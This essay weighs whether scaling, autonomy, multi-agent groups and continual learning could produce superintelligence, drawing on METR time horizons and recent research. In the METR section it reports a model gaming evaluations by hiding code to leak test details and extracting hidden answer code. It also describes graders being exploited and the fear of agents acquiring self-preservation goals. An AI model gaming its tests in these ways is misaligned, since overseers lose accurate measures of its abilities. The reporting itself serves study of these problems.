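Some ideas bring large gains only at scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a new architecture that reduces the compute needed for a small training run by at most 10% but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. The larger gain requires both the architecture and the larger run, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver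 of AI progress*, different assumptions could shift some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

The trend that Amodei extrapolates comes from a period when companies enlarged their training runs while thousands of researchers improved the data and methods. It would probably have been much flatter without those researchers, so it does not show that size alone is enough. It does support a broader forecast that models will keep improving if both the spending and the ideas continue.

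The record also gives little support to the view that a new approach is necessary. According to Genewein and colleagues, the efficiency gains came largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was a bigger step, but developers added it to existing models without replacing anything. So far, extending the method has been enough to sustain progress. Whether it will remain enough depends on what is still missing, which can't be determined from past trends.

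### Does theory set a limit?

Genewein and colleagues argue that there is no known theoretical barrier between the current paradigm and superintelligence. They start from AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which by definition gets the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence.

AIXI is a model of ideal intelligence as universal prediction plus planning. It treats every environment that a computer could simulate as a possible description of the world, and initially gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it lowers the weight of environments that predicted the observation badly. It then finds the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward across all the environments, and takes the first action.

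Today's models have something like both a predictor and a planner. Pretraining trains a network to predict very varied data, and Genewein and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that such training could in principle approach universal prediction. Search, reasoning at test time and agent software could supply the planning. If so, developers might reach superintelligence by improving the predictor and planner they already have.

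Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. No computer can run AIXI, and brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. The argument also assumes that a network can represent the right predictor and that training will find it. Whether reinforcement learning and agent software produce real planning is an open question. Genewein and colleagues also count research on continual learning and world models as part of the current paradigm. Their argument is a reason to doubt that the transformer must be replaced, but it does not show that scaling up today's methods would be enough.

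"In principle" can also hide an enormous cost. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, start from a classic result about tasks whose answers a computer can check. A general problem solver can handle any such task with a running time of at most

2^ℓ × T

where T is the time that the best specialised method would take and ℓ is the length of that method in bits. If the method takes 100 bits to write down, the general solver could need 10^30 times as long. Training helps by giving the solver reusable parts, so that it can describe good methods more briefly. If training saves 60 of the 100 bits, the factor falls to about 10^12.

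A system with unlimited computing power could solve any problem whose answers can be checked by trying every possible answer, without learning anything. Achille and Soatto conclude that graphs of accuracy against model size can mislead, and that researchers should instead measure success per unit of time or computation. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where adding computing power to naive search fails and the advances came from searching more cleverly. The claim that enough scaling would produce superintelligence therefore has little content unless it includes an estimate of the time or computation required.

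### Can the inputs keep growing?

The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use allow a simple test of what happens if one of the inputs stalls.

| What keeps improving | Annual growth in effective compute | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25 times | 2.9 |
| Hardware and algorithms, with flat spending | 4.5 times | 4.6 |
| Hardware and spending, with no better algorithms | 3.75 times | 5.2 |
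| Hardware alone | 1.5 times | 17 |

Losing any one input would delay the next thousandfold increase by a few years at most, but losing both higher spending and better algorithms would delay it by well over a decade.

Total AI computing capacity is already growing more slowly than the table's first row assumes. It grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, while better hardware and higher spending would give 3.75 times. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, at 4.6 times.

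Money is probably the tightest limit on scaling at the present rate. If annual spending started at $500 billion and grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach nearly $50 trillion in five years, more than a third of the world's present annual output. This growth has to slow within a few years unless AI makes the world economy much larger. Investors may also lose patience before then. Radar Digital lists a report of stagnant revenue at OpenAI and a forecast that the company will burn $45 billion in cash.

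Electricity severely limits the building of more data centres but, for now, limits the training of a single model less. The largest new sites are reaching a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A gigawatt can run roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. At typical efficiency, those chips would take about four days to perform 10^26 operations, the ceiling Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A hundred-day run at the same site could therefore use 25 times that much computing power.

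Companies also need those chips to serve customers, and larger models cost more to run for each answer. They need chips to test ideas too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55 times research compute raised to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling the compute available for experiments speeds up software progress by 37%, even with no additional researchers. If that is roughly right, algorithmic progress also depends on hardware, and a shortage of chips would slow it as well as scaling.

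Text is the input most likely to run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade. According to the Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would reduce the loss only from 1.94 to 1.85. Making both the model and the training text ten times larger would reduce it more. Better filtering cannot make up for the shortage indefinitely, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selections from the same archive of web pages.

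The usual reply is that models can generate more training data themselves, known as synthetic data. A model can rewrite existing text, work through problems whose answers software checks, or act in a simulation and record what happens. Training on unfiltered model output can make a model worse, but checking removes much of the bad material in fields such as mathematics and programming. Patel later named better synthetic data as one of the main reasons that training datasets had improved. His study with Han does not support this, because they did not investigate synthetic data and called its value a crucial open question. The fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 is more encouraging. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes it as confirmation that pretraining has not reached a limit. If there is a data wall, it had not stopped OpenAI by November 2026, although a test on computer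 code may be weak evidence about subjects where good data is scarcer and harder to check.

### Does reinforcement learning scale well enough?

If training text runs short, developers can shift more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems. Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this is a poor substitute. In graphs OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, raising the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much reasoning per answer. Ord estimated from these graphs that getting the same gain from more reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training.

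In his view, reinforcement learning had looked cheap because developers started with so little of it. When it takes up 1% of a training budget, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. When it costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Developers have since reached that stage, as Genewein and colleagues imply when they remark on the later training stages overtaking pretraining.

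Ord also blamed how little information each attempt provides. During pretraining, a model gets a correction on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the average falls to 0.08 bits per attempt.

One reply is that some bits of information are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is about how ordinary text is worded, while a pass or fail grade is about whether it can do the task. Kaplan's figures support this, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

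The 10,000-fold estimate also comes from one early model and one mathematics test, and researchers can make reinforcement learning more efficient, as they did with pretraining. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, so their progress did not require an enormous increase in training compute. Ord could still be right, because pretraining was also improving quickly in 2026, at least at OpenAI, and some of the gains attributed to reinforcement learning may have come from pretraining.

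Another reply is that developers can get some gains without more training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving when they can use far more computation on a task than they used on any task in training. Users must pay for that computation each time, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, in a little over three years, a hundred times as much reasoning per answer would cost what today's amount costs now. Developers can also train the next model on the successful answers, so that it needs less reasoning to reach them.

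Ord's objection remains strongest for long tasks. An agent that works on a project for a day may be graded only once, at the end, and the grade doesn't show which of its thousands of decisions were mistakes. Developers can add checks along the way, but for many projects nobody knows how to write them.

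## Does superintelligence need more autonomy?

Autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal over a long period with little human direction or correction. The long projects that require the most of it are also the hardest to grade in training. Autonomy combines several abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

### What autonomy consists of

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find out why its customers are leaving. The agent has to work for hours or days without further instructions. If it counts some customers twice, it has to notice and fix the error. It must choose subgoals, such as comparing the customers who left with those who stayed, and it may have to coordinate with other agents that are reading complaints or checking prices. An agent that also chose its own goals might decide that the company should focus on a different problem.

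How long an agent can work depends heavily on how well it recovers from errors. An agent that averages one mistake per thousand steps, and can't recover from any of them, has an even chance of completing a task of about 690 steps. If it learned to correct nine in ten of those mistakes, it would have the same chance of completing a task of about 6,900 steps, even if it improved at nothing else.

The researchers in this dispute emphasize different parts of autonomy. Amodei's "powerful AI" must work alone for days or weeks, but on tasks that people give it. Schulman focuses on recovering from errors, and complains that models have weak judgement and rarely check their own work well. Patel and Kokotajlo think AI must choose subgoals well, because an automated researcher has to decide which experiments to run. LeCun also stresses subgoals, and wants a system to plan by predicting the result of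 each possible action. Sutton thinks an agent must pursue goals in the world to learn at all.

Others consider some of this autonomy undesirable or irrelevant. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks an AI could be superintelligent without having goals of its own, and would be safer without them. Narayanan and Kapoor see autonomy largely as something people grant or withhold.

### How METR measures time horizons

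The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, which mostly tests whether a model can keep working and recover from its errors. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria clear enough for a computer to score. It pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which gives less weight to very slow times than an ordinary average would. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings.

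METR then connects the model to agent software that gives it tools, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, giving the probability P that the model completes a task that takes people time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is exactly 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

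The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand agents could do one each. METR means work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

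A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. For many of its failures, therefore, trying again would not have helped.

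*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest results, which show time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

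The models did worse on work that called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues, however, found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so these results may soon be out of date.

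### Why the measurements are getting less certain

METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail, so it is hard to measure the limits of those models. In March 2026, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. For example, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

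Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Cotra notes that METR has to guess human completion times more often for the longest tasks. If a task requires judgement, experts must also score the results, and they may disagree.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR identified and treated such runs.

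The rate of growth is more certain than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's earlier results, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

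### From 27 hours to a working year

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from a 27-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes log₂(2,000/27), or about 6.2, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months, so public models would reach a horizon of one working year in the autumn of 2028.

An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting point would shift this date by only 1.2 doublings, or about four months. The doubling time matters more. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated from models going back to 2019 that horizons doubled every 196 days. At that rate, a one-year horizon would arrive in 2030.

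Nobody has measured whether the trend continues beyond tasks of a few dozen hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase in length does not always make a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so models could pass through that range quickly. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. This somewhat supports the extrapolation, but a year-long project may involve difficulties that do not arise in a week-long one, such as a goal that changes halfway through.

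The extrapolation also uses the length of task that AI agents complete only half the time. That success rate may be good enough when someone checks the result, but *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from Gary Marcus's Substack, puts the reliability needed for unsupervised commercial use at between 95% and 99.9%. METR does not measure horizons at such high success rates because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones. Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate them in a 2025 essay on the half-life of AI agents' success rates. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its chance of finishing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The table uses h = 27 hours and assumes that horizons at every success rate double every 3.6 months.

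| Required success rate | Longest task now | Months until a 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 22 |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 28 |
| 95% | 2 hours | 36 |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 44 |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 56 |

These figures are rough because GPT-5's failures were not spread evenly across tasks. They suggest that requiring high reliability would delay year-long autonomous work by a year or two if the trend continued.

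Clear success criteria are a more serious condition. METR's tasks come with full instructions, while most work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people's opinions. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's data on how its agents perform in its own research. Without human help, they complete 46% of tasks that would take two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. The agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

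*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data like these to argue that METR's trend misleads people about real work. Naam compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work with the METR horizons implied by each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's observed horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

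Part of this gap may have causes other than weakness in the models. Naam is comparing real work with an estimate converted from another index, and people may give agents some tasks that nobody could do. Anthropic's agents may also be better, although the company redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But the gap is too large to dismiss, and Epoch AI reached a similar result with a different method. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met its standard for an employee.

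The slower growth that Naam found in real-world horizons matters more to the forecast than their shorter length. If real-world horizons are nine times shorter but double just as fast, they are only about 11 months behind. If they double much more slowly, METR's trend is of little use for predicting when AI will manage a year-long project in an ordinary workplace. But METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the horizons differ in length, and Naam's comparison covers only a few months at OpenAI, too short a period to overturn those trends.

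A model with a reliable one-year time horizon could finish software projects that take a competent newcomer a year. Even that would not make it superintelligent, because a superintelligence would have to do better work than the best experts, and a time horizon does not measure how far work exceeds the passing standard.

### Does autonomy come from scaling?

AI systems can now work on longer tasks because of larger, better-trained models and the agent software that runs them. The same software helps little with a weak model, which repeats its mistakes or loses track of the task.

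Much of the recent gain probably comes from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. It found no acceleration on another benchmark that gave models no external tools, a setup developers had not emphasised in reinforcement learning, but it had too little data to be sure. Pretraining alone would probably have improved models more evenly across subjects.

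Reinforcement learning on more tasks counts as scaling, but it takes more than computing power, because someone has to supply the tasks and a way of grading them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels at which people do progressively less of this work. At the first, people judge each of the model's attempts. At the second, they write or train reusable graders. At the third, the model gets rewards without human evaluation, for example from the observable results of its actions. At the fourth, it generates its own tasks and practice environments. At the fifth, which is still an ideal, the model, its tasks and its graders all improve together.

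Each step up the ladder removes a limit on scaling but makes errors harder to notice. A model might learn to produce answers that a faulty grader scores highly, and the grader might adapt to the model, so that scores rise while ability stagnates. Yang and colleagues therefore want independent tests of the model, the grader and the practice material. In the customer study, a grader could easily check the arithmetic, but judging whether the agent had investigated the right cause would be difficult.

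Scaling with better training and software could therefore keep increasing how long models can work and how well they recover from errors, without a new approach. There is less evidence about choosing subgoals, and the useless evaluations that models designed for METR are a bad sign. Choosing goals is a separate case, because companies mostly don't want models to do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, so this example doesn't show whether a model could set good priorities itself.

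### Could superintelligence do without autonomy?

An AI that answered every question better than the best experts would satisfy Bostrom's definition even if it never carried out a project. Bengio wants to build something of this kind. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data D. The other would answer questions by combining the theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

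P(y | x, D) = Σ P(θ | D) · P(y | x, θ)

Here x is a question, y is a possible answer and θ is a theory. Suppose two equally probable theories give a drug a 90% and a 10% chance of working, so the system answers 50%. Its training would reward accurate probabilities, not cured patients or satisfied users, so in theory it would have no incentive to distort its answer to influence what happens.

Bengio's main motive is safety. He fears that an AI trained to act in the world could acquire goals its developers never intended, including self-preservation. A Scientist AI could help people do research. It could also guard against harm from AI agents by estimating how likely an agent's action is to cause harm and blocking it if the probability is too high.

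In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed another alternative to a single autonomous agent, a growing collection of AI services that each have a limited task. One might design a circuit, another test it and a third estimate its cost. Some services would build better services, so AI development itself could become automated. Together, the services could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, although none would pursue a long-term goal of its own.

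The essayist Gwern Branwen had already set out the main objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An AI that only advises has to wait for a person to act, so a competitor that lets its AI act will be faster and cheaper. Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent than AIs that passively receive data, because agents can choose what to learn from. They can run the experiment that would teach them most, look up a missing fact or use more computation on the hard part of a problem.

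Companies have since built what Branwen predicted. They first sold chatbots that answered questions, then ran the same models in loops and let them write code and operate computers. OpenAI's researchers now use agents throughout the day, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Drexler was partly right too, since most of these agents do a limited task and then stop. But he imagined many specialised services, and one general model now does most of the jobs. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the Scientist AI, but it has a tiny fraction of the money that companies spend on agents.

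The commercial success of agents shows that customers want them, not that a non-agentic system would be less intelligent. Branwen's argument about learning is more relevant, and reinforcement learning supports it, since models became much better at reasoning by trying their own approaches to problems. However, a model that tries several ways to prove a theorem only chooses its next line of reasoning, and it needs no lasting goals or access to the outside world to do so. Superintelligence may therefore require models to choose how they reason without requiring them to act autonomously in the world.

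Bengio's proposed system would have more difficulty with research that depends on experiments. It could rank possible experiments by how much they would reveal, then leave people to carry them out. The research would then be limited by how fast people work, and the system might fail Genewein and colleagues' test of doing ten years of expert work in about one. Users would also be tempted to remove the delay by repeatedly asking the system which action would best achieve some goal and having software carry out the answer. A non-agentic superintelligence therefore seems possible in principle, but people would have to give up some of its usefulness to keep it non-agentic.

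### Could many agents be superintelligent together?

Companies and research fields do things that none of their members could do alone. Genewein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI and list large groups of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, new paradigms and recursive self-improvement. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, it would be enough to run ten billion AI instances for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

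OpenAI has already used a large group of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In the interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Patel says that 10,000 agents produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, an average of 13 million tokens each. A single agent at the same speed would have needed about a hundred years to write as much.

Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, sees these groups of agents as a form of test-time compute. OpenAI runs many lines of reasoning at once because a single long one could take years to produce an answer. He says this is less efficient than one long line because no agent has all the context. He also admits that "we don't have very good science" on groups of this size.

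Two simple calculations show what more agents can and can't add. If 1% of a project has to happen in sequence and agents can share the rest perfectly, N agents speed it up by a factor of

1 / (0.01 + 0.99/N)

A hundred agents would make the project 50 times faster, but 10,000 would make it only 99 times faster, and no number of agents could make it 100 times faster. These figures follow from Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to estimate the benefit of extra processors.

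The other calculation is the chance that a group of agents finds a solution at all. If each of N agents independently has a chance q of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With 10,000 agents and a q of one in 10,000, the group has a 63% chance. If q is one in a billion, the group's chance is 0.001%. Copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent. Agents that share partial results can do better than independent agents, because one agent's discovery may raise the others' chances.

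Naam thinks the available evidence favours the pessimistic reading. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he finds that adding agents helps much more with solving problems faster than with solving harder ones. In the experiments he reviewed, the gains on harder problems often shrank very quickly and may sometimes have stopped altogether. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains. In OpenAI's own research, token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

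The OpenAI figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a shortage of chips could limit experiments no matter how good the agents were. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns could improve. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who republished the essay, is unsure how much the limits of groups of agents matter while the models keep improving. A better model raises every agent's chance of success, which can make a hopeless search feasible.

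The Navier–Stokes result shows that a large group of agents can solve an extremely difficult problem, but not that solving it required 10,000 agents. Mathematics also suits groups unusually well, because agents can try many approaches and a proof checker can identify the one that works. In business strategy or the choice of a research programme, the group would have to decide for itself which of thousands of plausible answers to trust, and adding more agents will not help if they all share the same poor judgement. To meet Genewein and colleagues' standard, a group would have to make those decisions well too.

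## Does superintelligence need learning from experience?

People develop much of their judgement by doing a job. An editor who works on the same video channel for six months learns which jokes the audience likes and which shots the owner always cuts, and needs fewer corrections over time. A deployed language model lacks this ability to keep learning from experience, called continual learning, because its weights stay frozen and it usually loses its context between sessions.

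### Patel's argument about whole jobs

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that this gap keeps models from doing whole jobs. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools that would tidy transcripts, find clips to post and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, text-only tasks. The bigger problem was that he couldn't help them improve. After he rewrote a few paragraphs of a draft, the model began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

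He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from those instructions. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became, because players learn by hearing and adjusting their own sound.

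Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, because models could do many parts of a job but couldn't build up the context to do all of it. He gave even odds that by 2032, after six months of work, an AI video editor would understand his channel as well as a human would in the same time. Later in 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicted that AI companies would release early forms of continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level could take another five to ten years.

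In November 2026 Patel was still making the point, saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. This example doesn't show that the cause is an inability to learn from experience, because a video editor also has to watch hours of footage, operate editing software and judge comic timing, and a model might fail at any of these on its first day. A fairer test of Patel's argument would compare a model with a newly hired editor at the start and again six months later.

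Patel also thought that if models could learn on the job, their copies could pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. Such a system, in his view, might quickly become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms.

### Ways around frozen weights

Developers have four main ways of carrying experience forward.

| Method | Where the lesson is stored | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
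|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text the model is working from | At once | Space is limited, and old material competes with new |
| Notes and retrieval | Files outside the model | When software next finds the note | Notes leave things out, or turn up in the wrong task |
| Periodic retraining | The next model's weights | Weeks or months later | The developer must collect the lessons |
| Updating weights in use | The current model's weights, or a small addition to them | Minutes or hours later | The model may forget old skills or learn from bad feedback |

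A long context can hold months of office work. If an employee reads, hears and says 20,000 words a day, six months of work comes to about 2.5 million words, or roughly 3.3 million tokens. Google offered a context of two million tokens in 2024. Video takes up much more space. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models use about 300 tokens per second of video, so one hour takes up about a million tokens, and six months of a video editor's experience would not come close to fitting.

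Even when the material fits, the model may use it badly. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a growing record of an agent's work slows the model down and dilutes the parts that matter. The paper proposes a memory that the agent keeps revising, and argues that this can replace continuous updates to the weights.

An agent's notes can leave out information it needs later. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code often reversed an improvement they had worked hard to find together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. An agent can also be given notes that don't apply to its current task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that learns a rule for fixing one kind of bug, then finds the rule in its instructions when it is fixing another kind. The paper's solution is to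 control which tasks can retrieve each note.

Updating a model's weights while it is in use comes closest to how people learn. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did this during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, when it kept training on variations of the problems it was trying to solve. Most deployed models don't, partly because training a neural network on new material can make it forget what it learned earlier, a problem researchers have known about since the 1980s.

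### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network that learns something new can lose what it knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) traces the finding to the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. In 1989 they taught a small network to add one to various numbers, then taught it to add two. As it learned to add two, it forgot how to add one.

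This happens because a network stores many skills in the same weights. Imagine a tiny network with two weights that outputs

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a small network multiplies its two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. It has learned to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1), using w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Its developer then trains it to answer 3 when the input is (1, 0). The second input is 0, so only w₁ affects the answer, and training raises w₁ to 3. The network now answers 4 instead of 2 when the input is (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both correct answers, but the new training had no effect on w₂.

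The simplest remedy is to keep mixing old examples with new ones, which would lead this network to 3 and −1. This requires storing the old data and repeatedly training on it. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes a case at Bosch where this is often infeasible because the machines produce too much sensor data. The company has to predict maintenance needs for 25 product configurations introduced over five years. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning. The models in this case are far simpler than language models and do only one kind of task.

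Developers can also make important weights harder to change. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind, including Hassabis, proposed in 2017 that a network learning task B after task A should minimise

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_B is the error on the new task, θᵢ is a weight and θᵢ* is its value after training on task A. Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old skill. If λ is too high, the network can't learn the new task. Another option, which takes less compute, is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, called an adapter.

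Scaling doesn't obviously stop models from forgetting what they have learned. Fallah and colleagues cite research in which larger language models forgot more than smaller ones, although all of them were far smaller than today's frontier models.

### Experiments on learning during use

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether frontier models improve with experience in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. Each model works through a series of related problems. In one series, it answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the testers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

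The baseline is the same model facing each problem with no memory of the others. The benchmark measures what share of the possible improvement comes from experience:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A model that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%.

No system did much better than that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% with its whole history in context and 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its whole history, but only 8.6% with an elaborate system that maintains a playbook of lessons and cost more than three times as much to run. Keeping the whole history in context generally worked better than using systems built to manage memory, which fits Patel's complaint about summaries. The models also persisted in early mistakes after feedback had contradicted them.

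Stronger models did not necessarily learn better. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the weaker Sonnet 4.6, though their margins of error overlap. Even an ideal learner might not reach the maximum score, so a 25% gain doesn't mean that models learn a quarter as well as people. Each series was only tens of problems long, and no system updated its weights.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared weight updates with context as ways to learn from earlier tasks. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in one code library, managing files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and repairing queries to one database. The model made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from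 earlier tasks.

| What the model carried forward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight updates from self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weight updates from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in context (best version) | 49.4% |
| Past attempts in context and reinforcement learning (best version) | 51.6% |

Self-distillation shows a copy of the model a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one, then trains the original to imitate that copy.

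Context helped most because the model no longer had to rediscover how each environment worked. It looked up far less documentation, for example. But it also became careless, and on the database tasks it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Adding reinforcement learning to context restored much of the checking, and the model still needed few lookups. Context may therefore be better for storing facts about a workplace, and weight updates better for building habits.

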